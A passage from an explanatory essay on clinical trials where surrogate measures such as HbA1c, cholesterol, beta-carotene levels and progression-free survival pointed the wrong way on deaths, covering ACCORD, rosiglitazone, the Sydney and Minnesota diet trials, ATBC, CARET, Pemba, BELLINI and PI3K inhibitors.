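In the strict group, doctors kept adding drugs for patients whose HbA1c stayed high, so the harm may have fallen mainly on people who took more and more medicine with little response. If so, a safer strategy might be to try for a low HbA1c but abandon that target if the level has not fallen after some months. Researchers would have to test this by randomising patients to that strategy or to the standard target. Nobody can identify the responders before treatment begins, so the good results of past responders do not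 show that the strategy is safe.

*Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* reanalyses ACCORD with an adjustment for patients who switched treatment, and concludes that intensive therapy reduced deaths, the opposite of the original trial's finding. Such an adjustment depends on assumptions about why patients switched or how switching affected them, and the trial's data cannot fully test those assumptions. The randomised comparison does not need them, so it should carry more weight.

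### Rosiglitazone and the trials that followed

Rosiglitazone, which 91% of ACCORD's strict group took, was the subject of a separate dispute. The drug makes the body more sensitive to insulin. The FDA approved it in 1999 and European regulators in 2000, based on short trials that showed lower blood glucose and HbA1c (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate endpoints in trials*).

In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and found 43% higher odds of a heart attack with rosiglitazone (confidence interval 3% to 98%). The estimated odds of cardiovascular death were 64% higher, but the interval included no effect. The analysis had clear weaknesses, since most of the trials were short and not designed to detect heart attacks. There were only 158 heart attacks in all, so a few misclassified events could have changed the conclusion. But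 the manufacturer had sold the drug for eight years without a completed trial designed to test whether it raised the risk of heart attacks.

RECORD, which the manufacturer had begun earlier at the request of European regulators, followed 4,447 patients for almost six years. Its main outcome, cardiovascular death or a hospital stay for cardiovascular disease, was about as common with rosiglitazone as with older drugs (hazard ratio 0.99, interval 0.85 to 1.16). Heart failure was twice as common with rosiglitazone. The hazard ratio for heart attacks was 1.14 (interval 0.80 to 1.63), which is compatible with both no harm and the 43% increase in the pooled analysis. Slightly fewer patients died on rosiglitazone. Critics objected that doctors and patients knew who was taking each drug, and that this could have affected the events they reported.

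Ciani and colleagues write that rosiglitazone left the market in 2010, which is true of the European Union but not of the United States, where the FDA only restricted it. Researchers at Duke University then re-examined the data on deaths, heart attacks and strokes from the RECORD trial and got much the same results, and in 2013 the FDA lifted most of the restrictions. There is strong evidence that rosiglitazone raises the risk of heart failure, but whether it also raises the risk of heart attacks is unclear. No trial has shown that it raises total deaths, so it should not be listed with the drugs in CAST. Its history does show that doctors can prescribe a drug for years for its effect on HbA1c without knowing what it does to the heart.

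In December 2008, partly because of this dispute, the FDA began to require evidence on cardiovascular events for new diabetes drugs. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8. If it was still above 1.3, the company had to run a further trial after approval to bring it below 1.3. Companies therefore ran trials with thousands of patients to prove that their drugs did no serious harm. (In 2020 the FDA proposed replacing these thresholds with broader safety requirements.)

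Some of those trials found large benefits. Empagliflozin, which makes the kidneys pass glucose into the urine, cut deaths from 8.3% to 5.7% in a trial of about 7,000 patients with cardiovascular disease (hazard ratio 0.68, confidence interval 0.57 to 0.82). Liraglutide, which imitates a gut hormone, cut deaths by 15%. Saxagliptin also lowered HbA1c, but it did not reduce cardiovascular events, and hospital stays for heart failure rose by 27%.

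No one could have predicted these differences from HbA1c. Empagliflozin lowered it by about half a percentage point more than placebo at first, and by less later, which is too little to explain a one-third fall in deaths. The drug also removes salt and water from the body, which probably reduces the strain on the heart. In ACCORD, the gap in HbA1c between the groups was about twice as large, and more patients died in the group with the lower HbA1c.

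## Vegetable oils, beta-carotene and iron in nutrition trials

Advice on diet reaches far more people than any diabetes drug, and most of them are healthy, so a harm too small for any doctor to notice can still kill many people. Trials that count deaths are harder to run for food than for drugs, because people must keep to a diet for years, they usually know what they are eating, and anyone who gives up one food has to eat more of another. So nutrition researchers have relied heavily on blood readings and on cohort studies, which follow people who chose their own diets. Several of the randomised trials that did count deaths gave results their organisers had not expected.

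### The case for vegetable oil

Butter, cheese and meat are rich in saturated fat, while most vegetable oils are rich in polyunsaturated fat. The most common polyunsaturated fat in food is linoleic acid, an omega-6 fat that makes up about three quarters of safflower oil and just over half of corn oil. Omega-3 fats, which come from fish and some plant oils such as soybean, are also polyunsaturated but have different effects in the body.

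By the 1950s, three findings suggested that vegetable oil would prevent heart attacks, according to *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*. Populations that ate more saturated fat had higher cholesterol, people with higher cholesterol had more heart disease, and in short feeding experiments saturated fat raised cholesterol while polyunsaturated fat lowered it a little. This reasoning became known as the diet-heart hypothesis. In 1961 the American Heart Association advised people who had had a heart attack to eat less saturated fat and somewhat more polyunsaturated fat. No randomised trial had yet tested whether changing the type of fat these patients ate reduced their risk.

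The effect on cholesterol was predictable enough for the physiologist Ancel Keys to write a formula for it:

change in cholesterol = 1.3 × (2ΔS − ΔP)

Cholesterol is in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) of blood, and ΔS and ΔP are the changes in saturated and polyunsaturated fat as percentages of total calories. Someone who switches 5% of their total calories from saturated to polyunsaturated fat has a ΔS of −5 and a ΔP of 5, so the formula predicts a fall of 19.5 mg/dL, or about a tenth of a typical reading.

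### The Sydney Diet Heart Study

Between 1966 and 1973, researchers in Sydney tested the diet in 458 men aged 30 to 59 who had recently had a heart attack or, in a minority of cases, severe angina. They randomly assigned 221 men to get about 15% of their calories from polyunsaturated fat and less than 10% from saturated fat. These men received safflower oil and a margarine made from it to replace butter, ordinary margarine and animal fat. The other 237 received no advice about diet, though some switched to polyunsaturated margarine anyway. The median follow-up was 39 months.

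The full results appeared forty years later in *Use of dietary linoleic acid for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease* (Ramsden, Zamora and colleagues, 2013). The paper gives deaths as percentages, and the counts below are calculated from those percentages.

| | Safflower oil | Control | Hazard ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in cholesterol after a year | −13.3% | −5.5% | |
| Deaths from any cause | 39 (17.6%) | 28 (11.8%) | 1.62 (1.00 to 2.64) |
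| Deaths from coronary heart disease | 36 (16.3%) | 24 (10.1%) | 1.74 (1.04 to 2.92) |

That is about one extra death for every 17 men on the diet, a larger absolute harm than in CAST, the trial of heart rhythm drugs. But the evidence is much weaker, because the Sydney estimate is based on 67 deaths and its confidence interval begins at 1.00. The original protocol is lost and the surviving records do not list a main outcome, so Ramsden and colleagues chose deaths from any cause. The diet is unlikely to have benefited these men and more likely than not harmed them, but another trial of the same size could easily have found no difference.

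Ramsden and colleagues suggest that the harm came from linoleic acid itself. It is the most abundant fatty acid in LDL particles and oxidises easily. Its oxidation products occur in diseased arteries and, in laboratory studies, promote several steps of the disease. Smoking and heavy drinking speed up oxidation, and about 70% of the men smoked when the trial began. A diet high in linoleic acid could therefore reduce the amount of LDL while making each particle more harmful.

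The data support this idea only modestly. Within the safflower group, men whose linoleic acid intake rose by an extra 5% of calories had a 29% higher death rate. But how much oil the men ate depended on their own behaviour, so this comparison has the same weakness as comparing diabetic patients who reached their blood sugar target with those who did not. The link between polyunsaturated fat and cardiovascular death was also stronger in smokers and drinkers when the researchers analysed all the men together, but they found no such difference within the safflower group alone.

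### The Minnesota Coronary Experiment

A far larger trial, co-led by Keys, ran from 1968 to 1973 in six state mental hospitals and a nursing home in Minnesota. The hospitals served every meal, so the investigators controlled the diet much more closely than in Sydney. Kitchens replaced the fat in beef, milk and cheese with corn oil and made the two diets look alike, and neither patients nor staff knew who was getting which. The investigators randomised 9,570 people, of whom 9,423 received a study diet.

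The corn oil diet cut saturated fat from 18.5% of calories to 9.2% and raised polyunsaturated fat by about 11 percentage points. Keys's formula predicts that this would lower cholesterol by 1.3 × (2 × 9.3 + 10.9), or about 38 mg/dL, roughly 18% of the patients' average. *Re-evaluation of the traditional diet-heart hypothesis* (Ramsden, Zamora and colleagues, 2016) reports that, among the 2,355 people who stayed for at least a year, cholesterol fell by 13.8% on the corn oil diet and 1.0% on the control diet. In the corn oil patients who missed hardly any meals, it fell by 18.0%, almost exactly as predicted.

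The diet did not reduce deaths in the whole group or in any subgroup that the investigators had planned to examine, and it did not clearly increase them. *Revisiting the diet-heart hypothesis* (Beinortas, Mahtani and Nunan, 2017) reports 269 deaths among the 4,756 people assigned to corn oil and 248 among the 4,814 controls. The risk ratio is 1.10 (95% confidence interval about 0.93 to 1.30). *Dietary fats* (Veerman, 2016), an editorial published with the 2016 paper, reports higher mortality in the corn oil group. More people in that group did die, but chance could easily have produced the difference.

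The extra deaths occurred among people over 65. In that group, 190 of 953 died on corn oil and 162 of 958 on the control diet, a difference that could be due to chance (risk ratio 1.18, interval 0.98 to 1.42). Among younger patients, slightly fewer died on corn oil than on the control diet, 79 against 86. The rate of heart attacks and sudden deaths was similar on both diets, at 27.2 per 1,000 person-years with corn oil and 25.7 without. *The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis and the Keys Equation Defined the Dietary Guidelines* cites these rates from the trial's 1989 report.

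#### A short time on the diet

Minnesota was discharging patients from its mental hospitals during these years, and the investigators followed people only while they were in hospital. The Harvard nutrition researcher Walter Willett replied to the 2016 paper in *Re: Re-evaluation of the traditional diet-heart hypothesis*, noting that about 75% of the patients left within a year and only 17% remained after two. The investigators had expected to need at least three years to see a benefit, but the average person stayed in the trial for about 15 months.

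Even ignoring the short exposure, the trial was too small to refute the hypothesis. In Gordon's pool of 50 cholesterol trials, a 10% fall in cholesterol was associated with 9% fewer coronary deaths. At that rate, the Minnesota diet would have prevented about one coronary death in nine. If fewer than half of all deaths were coronary, total deaths would have fallen by less than 6%. The confidence interval for total deaths includes reductions of up to 7%, so the result is compatible with the full predicted benefit, as well as with a 30% increase in deaths.

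Beinortas and colleagues also object that, in the second year, 15 more of the older patients left the control group than left the corn oil group, and nobody recorded why. If all 15 had died, the relative difference between the older groups would be about half as large. That assumption is extreme, since many patients were leaving these hospitals for other reasons, but it shows how sensitive the estimate for older people is to missing data.

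#### The 22% figure

In the best-known result from the 2016 paper, each 30 mg fall in cholesterol went with a 22% higher risk of death (hazard ratio 1.22, interval 1.14 to 1.32). This figure compares people whose cholesterol fell a lot with people whose cholesterol fell less, among those who stayed in the trial for at least a year. Ramsden and colleagues call the analysis observational. Because it doesn't compare the randomised groups, it can't establish that lowering cholesterol killed patients, though some readers have taken it that way.

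The control group's results are a good reason to doubt that the falls in cholesterol caused the deaths. Average cholesterol barely changed in that group, so corn oil probably had little to do with any large falls there. Yet a 30 mg/dL fall was associated with a 28% higher risk of death in the control group, compared with 22% in the corn oil group. The association was also confined to people aged 65 and over. Cholesterol drops when people are seriously ill or losing weight, so the most likely explanation is that patients' cholesterol fell because they were already dying. Ramsden and colleagues adjusted for changes in weight and blood pressure, which made little difference, but these are crude measures of how ill someone is.

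The paper also reports that 31 of 76 autopsied patients from the corn oil group (41%) had at least one area of dead heart muscle, compared with 16 of 73 from the control group (22%). Ramsden and colleagues found only 149 of the 295 autopsy files and call the result provisional. Willett adds that these patients had been on the diets for less than a year on average, too short for diet to have much visible effect on the arteries.

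### How the results were lost and found

The Sydney investigators reported in 1978 that more men had died in the safflower oil group than in the control group, but they did not report cardiovascular deaths by group. Later reviewers of diet and heart disease left the trial out of their pooled analyses because they needed cardiovascular outcomes. That breakdown was not published until 35 years after the original report.

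Boonseng Leelarthaepin, one of the original investigators, still had the data on a magnetic tape, which a specialist company converted to a modern format. Ramsden's group accepted only variables that exactly matched figures in the trial's old publications, and Leelarthaepin then checked them. The group could not identify some variables from the trial's punch cards, but it recovered the causes of death, cholesterol readings and diet records.

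The Minnesota investigators presented results at a conference in 1975 but didn't publish a full paper until 1989, sixteen years after the trial ended. The paper reported no benefit, but left out the results by age, the autopsies and the relation between cholesterol and death. Much of what is known about deaths in the trial comes from a 1981 master's thesis by Steven Broste, which Ramsden's group found along with tapes and paper files. The raw data for the full group are still missing. Beinortas and colleagues note that the surviving reports disagree on the number of deaths (477 in the thesis, 517 in the later papers) and give totals for participants ranging from 9,057 to 9,570. The *BMJ* attached the thesis to a correction notice (2024) after the link to it stopped working.

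Willett rejects the suggestion that the Minnesota investigators hid their findings, because the 1989 paper reported the main result. Ramsden and colleagues do not allege concealment either. They suggest that the investigators could not tell whether the theory was wrong or the trial had failed, because so many patients had left, and that journals might have rejected a result that so contradicted accepted opinion. Both explanations are plausible, and neither requires bad faith. The excess deaths in the lorcainide trial were also published late, after 13 years.

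Delay of this kind distorts the evidence even if nobody intends it. Ramsden and colleagues pooled five trials that replaced saturated fat with oils rich in linoleic acid. The hazard ratio for coronary death is 1.13 (interval 0.83 to 1.54) across all five trials, but about 0.9 (roughly 0.65 to 1.25) without the Sydney and Minnesota trials. Neither estimate is precise, but a reviewer who lacked the Sydney and Minnesota results would have thought that the oils probably helped.

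### The dispute over linoleic acid

#### Trans fats in the margarine

Manufacturers used to harden vegetable oil by adding hydrogen, which creates trans fats. These raise LDL and the risk of heart disease. Both trials gave the treated group margarine, and neither measured the margarine's trans fat content. *Saturated fats, dairy foods and cardiovascular health* (Givens, 2022) argues that trans fats may have influenced both results.

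Ramsden and colleagues reply that the control diet in Minnesota included ordinary margarine and shortening, the main sources of trans fat at the time, while the corn oil diet did not. In Sydney, the men in the safflower group were told to replace both with safflower products. The investigators also chose soft margarines because they lowered cholesterol, which suggests a low trans fat content. Willett counters that lightly hardened margarine may contain more of the most dangerous kinds of trans fat than fully hardened margarine.

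Ramsden's group has the better argument about the Minnesota trial, because the control patients probably ate more trans fat overall, which would have made corn oil look better than it was. The Sydney trial is less clear, because the control group chose its own food and nobody knows how much margarine either group ate.

#### Trials that also raised omega-3

Safflower and corn oil supply linoleic acid with almost no omega-3. Other trials used soybean oil or added fish, which raised intake of both fats. Ramsden and colleagues analysed the two groups of trials separately in 2013. Coronary deaths were higher in the three trials that raised linoleic acid alone (hazard ratio 1.33, interval 0.99 to 1.79), while cardiovascular deaths were lower in the four that also raised omega-3 (0.79, interval 0.63 to 0.99). The researchers concluded that omega-3 may explain the benefits credited to polyunsaturated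 fat in general.

That may be right, but nobody randomised patients between the two kinds of oil. The two sets of trials also differed in their patients, their length and the other advice they gave. One of the three linoleic acid trials was so small that its interval runs from 0.58 to 37, so the first estimate depends almost entirely on the Sydney and Minnesota trials.

Omega-3 also affects how far the results apply today. *Saturated Fatty Acids and Cardiovascular Disease* (Briggs, Petersen and Kris-Etherton, 2017) cites a pooled analysis in which diets that raised both omega-3 and omega-6 fats cut heart attacks and coronary deaths by 22% (interval 7% to 35%). These diets are closer to current advice than the Minnesota diet, in which linoleic acid, an omega-6 fat, supplied 13% of calories. The usual recommendation is 5% to 10%, and Americans now get about 7%.

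#### Cohort studies

Many cohort studies link linoleic acid to lower coronary risk. Farvid and colleagues (2014) pooled 13 of them and found that replacing 5% of calories from saturated fat with linoleic acid was associated with 9% fewer coronary events and 13% fewer coronary deaths. These studies followed people on ordinary diets for many years, which the trials could not do. But people who choose vegetable oil over butter also tend to look after their health in other ways. Veerman suggests that the belief in polyunsaturated fat may even have been self-fulfilling, because health-conscious people took the advice and then lived longer for other reasons. Researchers adjust for smoking, exercise and income, but cannot measure every such difference. Other pooled analyses of cohort studies have found no association.

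#### Reviews and official advice

A review's conclusions depend largely on which trials it includes. In 2017 the American Heart Association based its advice on four trials, excluding Sydney and Minnesota, and concluded that replacing saturated with polyunsaturated fat cuts coronary heart disease by about 30%. Givens cites Heileson's objection that those trials did not control other differences between the diets, such as trans fat. One of the four also switched the diets of two whole hospitals instead of randomising individual patients.

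Cochrane, which reviews medical trials by strict published methods, reached more cautious conclusions. Its 2018 review of omega-6 fats covered 19 trials with about 6,500 people and found no effect on total deaths (risk ratio 1.00, interval 0.88 to 1.12). Its 2020 review of cutting saturated fat, whatever replaced it, covered almost 60,000 people. It included the Sydney trial but excluded the Minnesota trial because its average follow-up was too short. Cutting saturated fat had little or no effect on deaths but reduced cardiovascular events by 17% (2% to 30%).

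In *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Steen and colleagues (2025) pooled 17 trials and separated people by risk of heart disease. They concluded that reducing saturated fat does little over five years for people at low risk, but may prevent deaths and heart attacks in people at high risk. The men in the Sydney trial were at very high risk because they had all just had a heart attack or angina, yet that trial's result was in the opposite direction from the pooled result for such patients.

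Official advice has changed less than the argument might suggest. In 2019, Britain's Scientific Advisory Committee on Nutrition kept its limit of 10% of calories from saturated fat. According to Givens, it found adequate trial evidence both that replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat prevents cardiovascular events and that it does not change cardiovascular deaths. The *Dietary Guidelines for Americans* published in January 2026 also keep the 10% limit. They recommend olive oil first for cooking but list butter and beef tallow, which are both high in saturated fat, as other options.

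The trials show that researchers could predict an oil's effect on cholesterol almost to the percentage point and still not know whether it would save lives. Statins lower LDL and reliably prevent heart attacks, but it is unsafe to assume that every food or drug that lowers cholesterol will do the same. The trials do not justify a return to butter, since none of them shows that saturated fat is beneficial, and they do not show that linoleic acid in ordinary amounts is dangerous.

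### Beta-carotene in smokers

Beta-carotene is the orange pigment in carrots, and leafy green vegetables contain it too. The body turns some of it into vitamin A. It can also neutralise reactive molecules that damage DNA. Tobacco smoke contains many of these molecules, so researchers had a good theoretical reason to think beta-carotene might prevent lung cancer.

The observational evidence was also strong. People who ate more fruit and vegetables had less lung cancer, and so did people with more beta-carotene in their blood. Menkes and colleagues (1986) studied stored blood from Maryland and found that the odds of later developing lung cancer were 2.2 times as high in the fifth of people with the lowest beta-carotene levels as in the fifth with the highest.

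Two large trials then gave beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer. The Finnish trial, ATBC, enrolled men aged 50 to 69 who had been smoking about a pack a day for 36 years on average. Half of them took beta-carotene, and half of each group also took vitamin E, which had no effect on lung cancer. The American trial, CARET, combined beta-carotene with vitamin A.

| | ATBC (1994) | CARET (1996) |
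| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 29,133 male smokers | 18,314 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers |
| Daily beta-carotene | 20 mg | 30 mg, with 25,000 units of vitamin A |
| Typical follow-up | 6 years | 4 years |
| Lung cancers, with and without beta-carotene | 474 and 402 | 229 and 159 |
| Ratio for lung cancer | 1.18 (1.03 to 1.36) | 1.28 (1.04 to 1.57) |
| Ratio for death from any cause | 1.08 (1.01 to 1.16) | 1.17 (1.03 to 1.33) |

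(CARET's treated group was larger and contributed more years of follow-up, so its raw counts exaggerate the difference.)

In ATBC, the supplement caused about one extra lung cancer for every 200 men over six years. The extra deaths came mainly from lung cancer and heart disease. CARET was already under way when the ATBC results appeared, and its investigators stopped the supplements in January 1996, 21 months early. Either trial alone might have been a chance result, since the lower ends of their confidence intervals are close to 1, but two independent trials with the same unexpected finding are much more convincing.

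The supplement raised the median blood level of beta-carotene in the treated Finnish men about 17-fold, to around 3 mg per litre, far higher than most people could reach by eating vegetables. By the reasoning behind the trials, their risk of lung cancer should have fallen sharply.

Among the men in ATBC who did not take beta-carotene, those who had more of it in their blood at the start developed less lung cancer, as in the earlier studies. The association was therefore real, but beta-carotene was probably not the reason for it. A high level mostly shows that someone eats plenty of vegetables, which contain many other substances. Heavy smokers tend to have low levels because they eat fewer vegetables and because smoke destroys beta-carotene. Statistical adjustment for smoking cannot fully remove this difference, because people's reports of how much they smoke are only a rough guide to how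 much smoke reaches their lungs.

This explains why the supplement failed to help, but not why it did harm, which seems to depend on smoking. In ATBC, beta-carotene raised lung cancer incidence by 25% in men who smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day and had no visible effect in lighter smokers. In the Physicians' Health Study, 22,071 American doctors, of whom only 11% smoked, took beta-carotene or a placebo for about 12 years, and it made no difference to cancer or deaths. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the doses and the people also differed.

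Experiments in ferrets, which absorb beta-carotene much as humans do, suggest a possible mechanism. Wang and colleagues (1999) gave the animals a high dose and exposed some to tobacco smoke. In the animals that had both, the cells lining the airways changed in a way that often precedes cancer, and the lungs contained less retinoic acid, a product of vitamin A that restrains cell growth. Smoke seems to break beta-carotene into fragments that speed up the destruction of retinoic acid, so a large dose could remove the protection researchers expected it to provide. Other laboratory work suggests that the fragments damage DNA directly, or switch on enzymes that turn substances in smoke into active carcinogens. Nobody has shown which of these processes caused the cancers in the trials.

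In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises doctors, recommended against taking beta-carotene supplements to prevent cancer or heart disease. The trials tested supplements, so they are not evidence against eating carrots.

### Iron and folic acid in Pemba

Iron deficiency is a common cause of anaemia in young children, and severe anaemia is dangerous. Iron supplements raise haemoglobin in deficient children, so international agencies recommended routine iron and folic acid supplements wherever anaemia was widespread. Many of those places also have malaria, and doctors had suspected for decades that iron might make infections worse.

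A trial on Pemba, a Tanzanian island where malaria was then very common, tested the policy in 24,076 children aged between one month and three years. About two thirds received daily iron and folic acid, with or without zinc, and the rest a placebo. The safety board stopped the iron and folic acid groups in August 2003. Sazawal and colleagues (2006) reported these results in the *Lancet*:

| Outcome | Change with iron and folic acid | 95% confidence interval |
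| --- | --- | --- |
| Death or hospital admission | 12% more | 2% to 23% more |
| Hospital admission | 11% more | 1% to 23% more |
| Death | 15% more | 7% fewer to 41% more |

The Pemba trial found a clear increase in the combined outcome of death or hospital admission, which mostly reflects admissions because far more children were admitted than died. The estimate for deaths alone also showed an increase, but chance could explain it. The trial is therefore good evidence that the supplements caused serious illness, but only weak evidence that they caused deaths.

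Children in a smaller study within the trial had blood tests and better treatment for malaria. Among them, those who lacked iron and were anaemic at the start did better with the supplement, while those with enough iron may have done worse. This suggests that the harm came from giving iron to children who did not need it. But because the smaller study also improved malaria treatment, it cannot separate the value of testing for iron deficiency from that of treating malaria.

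Malaria parasites and many bacteria need iron to multiply, and the body responds to infection by withholding iron from the blood. Iron deficiency may therefore give some protection where malaria is common, just as narrowed blood vessels may have protected the children in shock in the FEAST trial. A daily dose of iron can briefly put more iron into the blood than its carrier proteins can hold, leaving some available to microbes. The dose also prompts the bone marrow to make young red cells, which malaria parasites invade easily. Folic acid may have contributed separately, because one of the malaria drugs then in use on the island works by depriving the parasite of folate.

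In a sister trial in southern Nepal, where malaria was rare, iron and folic acid had almost no effect on deaths. A 2016 Cochrane review concluded that iron does not increase malaria where children have access to prevention or treatment, but does where they have neither. The World Health Organization now recommends daily iron for young children in places where anaemia is very common, provided that areas with malaria also have measures to prevent, diagnose and treat it. A trial that measured only haemoglobin could not have shown the need for this condition, because a rise in haemoglobin looks the same in Pemba as in Nepal.

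## Blood cancer drugs that delayed progression but raised deaths

Even in advanced cancer, where many patients die within a few years, companies often judge new drugs by a surrogate such as progression-free survival, the time from randomisation until the cancer grows by a set amount or the patient dies, whichever comes first. Overall survival is the time from randomisation until death from any cause. In several trials, blood cancer drugs lengthened progression-free survival but raised deaths, even though progression-free survival counts deaths that occur before the cancer progresses.

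Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, classify progression-free survival as a surrogate because the threshold of tumor growth that counts as progression is arbitrary and patients do not notice when they cross it. In multiple myeloma, a cancer of the cells that make antibodies, doctors usually detect progression from the level of an abnormal antibody in the blood or urine.

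### How the two measures come apart

Suppose 1,000 patients receive standard treatment and another 1,000 receive the same treatment plus a new drug. In both groups, a fifth of the patients whose cancer progresses die before the trial ends.

| | Standard treatment | With the new drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Died before progression | 20 | 100 |
| Cancer progressed | 500 | 300 |
| Died after progression | 100 | 60 |
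| Progression or death, whichever came first | 520 | 400 |
| Deaths from any cause | 120 | 160 |

The drug's side effects kill 80 more patients before their cancer progresses, but the cancer progresses in 200 fewer patients. Progression-free survival counts a death and a rise in a blood test equally, so it improves, with 23% fewer events, even though deaths rise by a third.

A drug can also cause harm that appears only later, for example by weakening the immune system for months or leaving behind a cancer that resists other treatments. If 40% of the new drug's patients died after progression instead of 20%, there would be 60 more deaths but progression-free survival would be the same, because that measure doesn't count anything that happens after the cancer grows.

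The third problem is that some patients leave a trial before anyone has recorded progression. The usual statistical method counts them up to the day they leave, then assumes they would have fared like those who stayed. Suppose 20 of 100 patients stop almost at once because of side effects, and 16 of them progress within six months without the trial recording it. Of the 80 who stay, 24 progress. The method gives an estimate of 30% progressing, when the true figure is 40%. Kemp and Prasad think this may have happened in BOLERO-2, a trial of everolimus in breast cancer. The drug lengthened progression-free survival by 6.5 months but did not improve overall survival. In their reanalysis, the 6.5-month gain could disappear under different assumptions about the patients who left, so the result was fragile, though not necessarily wrong.

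### Venetoclax in multiple myeloma

Venetoclax blocks BCL-2, a protein that keeps some cancer cells alive. It was already approved for other blood cancers when the BELLINI trial tested it in myeloma that had returned or stopped responding after one to three earlier treatments. The investigators randomised 291 patients, two thirds to venetoclax and one third to placebo. Everyone also took two standard drugs, bortezomib and dexamethasone.

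Venetoclax worked very well by the usual measures of cancer control. In an FDA analysis (2019), median progression-free survival was 22.4 months with venetoclax and 11.5 months with placebo (hazard ratio 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.90). The cancer responded in 82% of patients on venetoclax and 68% on placebo. But patients on venetoclax died at about twice the rate of those on placebo (hazard ratio 2.03, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 3.94).

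| Data up to | Median follow-up | Deaths, venetoclax (194 patients) | Deaths, placebo (97 patients) | Ratio of risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2018 | 18 months | 41 (21%) | 11 (11%) | 1.9 |
| September 2019 | 29 months | 64 (33%) | 24 (25%) | 1.3 |
| Final analysis | 46 months | 78 (40%) | 36 (37%) | 1.1 |

In March 2019 the FDA stopped new patients from joining BELLINI, which had finished recruiting in 2017, and suspended recruitment to other myeloma trials of the drug. Patients who were benefiting could continue if they consented again.

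*Venetoclax or placebo in combination with bortezomib and dexamethasone* (Kumar, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) reports a final hazard ratio for death of 1.19 (0.80 to 1.77). That interval is compatible with no increase in deaths, or even a fall of a fifth. The excess deaths in the venetoclax group occurred early. Of the patients still alive at the first count, 24% of the venetoclax group and 29% of the placebo group died by the end. Venetoclax may have saved some lives later by controlling the cancer, or the early deaths may have removed the frailest patients and left a hardier group. It is unclear from the trial which explanation is right. Kumar and colleagues advise against the drug for myeloma patients in general. That is sensible, since the drug doubled the time to progression but produced no visible gain in survival after almost four years.

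#### The role of infections

The ASCO Post's *Addition of Venetoclax to Bortezomib/Dexamethasone in Relapsed or Refractory Multiple Myeloma* breaks down the first set of deaths. Thirteen patients on venetoclax and one on placebo died within 30 days of their last dose, and eight of the 13 deaths involved infections. The venetoclax group had 40 deaths in total, compared with about 22 expected at the placebo group's rate. About 11 of the 18 extra deaths occurred within 30 days of the last dose.

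As in CAST, the ordinary record of side effects gave little warning. About 80% of the venetoclax group and 77% of the placebo group had an infection, and 28% and 27% had a serious one. Severe side effects overall were equally common in both groups. But infections killed eight patients in the venetoclax group and none in the placebo group. This difference could be due to chance. The venetoclax group was twice as large, so all eight deaths would fall in that group about 4% of the time even if the drug had no effect. A real effect is plausible, though, because venetoclax lowered the count of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria.

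#### Patients with a particular genetic change

In some myelomas, chromosomes 11 and 14 have exchanged pieces of DNA, a change known as t(11;14). These cancers tend to depend on BCL-2. BELLINI included only 35 such patients, but their median progression-free survival was 36.8 months on venetoclax and 9.3 months on placebo (hazard ratio 0.17, 0.06 to 0.45) (Cortese, 2025, *Venetoclax Combo Achieves Mixed Results in Relapsed/Refractory Multiple Myeloma*).

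The evidence on survival is much weaker. *Exploring the current molecular landscape and management of multiple myeloma patients* gives a hazard ratio for death of 0.61 (0.16 to 2.32) in patients with t(11;14). In patients with neither t(11;14) nor high BCL-2 activity, the ratio was 1.38 (0.84 to 2.27), but the investigators chose that comparison only after seeing the data. Both intervals include 1, which means no effect, and they overlap widely. BELLINI therefore does not show that the drug reduces deaths in patients with the marker or increases them in patients without it.

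Later trials selected patients by this marker. In one small early trial, 96% of patients with t(11;14) had at least a very good response to venetoclax combined with dexamethasone and another drug, daratumumab, as *Clinical experiences with venetoclax and other pro-apoptotic agents in lymphoid malignancies* reports. Such a trial says little about deaths. The larger test was CANOVA, which randomised 263 patients with t(11;14) to dexamethasone plus either venetoclax or pomalidomide, an established myeloma drug. Popat, Beksac and colleagues (2025), in *Venetoclax-Dexamethasone Versus Pomalidomide-Dexamethasone in t(11;14)-Positive Relapsed/Refractory Multiple Myeloma*, report these results:

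| | Venetoclax | Pomalidomide | Hazard ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer responded | 62% | 35% | |
| Median progression-free survival | 9.9 months | 5.8 months | 0.82 (0.60 to 1.14) |
| Median overall survival | 32.4 months | 26.9 months | 0.86 (0.61 to 1.20) |
| Deaths during or soon after treatment | 16 (12%) | 8 (6%) | |

CANOVA missed its main goal because chance could explain the difference in progression-free survival. The ASCO Post's *Studies Explore Efficacy of Venetoclax in t(11;14)-Positive Myeloma* describes a further analysis in which the difference was significant, but the investigators had not planned that analysis in advance. The comparison drug was itself effective, so CANOVA does not contradict the BELLINI subgroup result, but it leaves much less reason to trust that result, which came from 35 people. Early deaths were again about twice as common with venetoclax,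 although overall survival was, if anything, slightly longer.

### The PI3K inhibitors

Idelalisib, duvelisib and umbralisib block PI3K-delta, an enzyme that passes on survival signals inside B cells, a type of white blood cell. Doctors used these drugs to treat chronic lymphocytic leukaemia and slow-growing lymphomas, which are cancers of B cells. Healthy immune cells also use the enzyme, so blocking it can lead to severe infections or immune attacks on the patient's gut, liver and lungs.

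The FDA initially approved PI3K inhibitors based on progression-free survival or response rate, the share of patients whose cancer shrinks by a set amount. AJMC's *PI3K Inhibitors Face Challenges in Hematologic Malignancies* reports that six randomised trials completed after approval raised concerns about survival. Several approvals had relied on trials in which everyone took the drug. Such trials can measure response, because these cancers seldom shrink much on their own, but like the early study of milrinone, they cannot show whether the drug causes extra deaths.

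Idelalisib went on sale in the United States in 2014. In its first large randomised trial, fewer patients with relapsed leukaemia died with the drug than without it. Later trials added it to other treatments, often in people at an earlier stage of disease, who could expect to live longer. In one of these, for patients with untreated leukaemia, the FDA counted 12 deaths among 157 patients on idelalisib and 4 among 154 in the control group. The hazard ratio was 3.34, with an interval from 1.08 to 10.39, so the true increase in the death rate could be anywhere from slight to tenfold. Gilead, the drug's maker, stopped that trial and several others in 2016.

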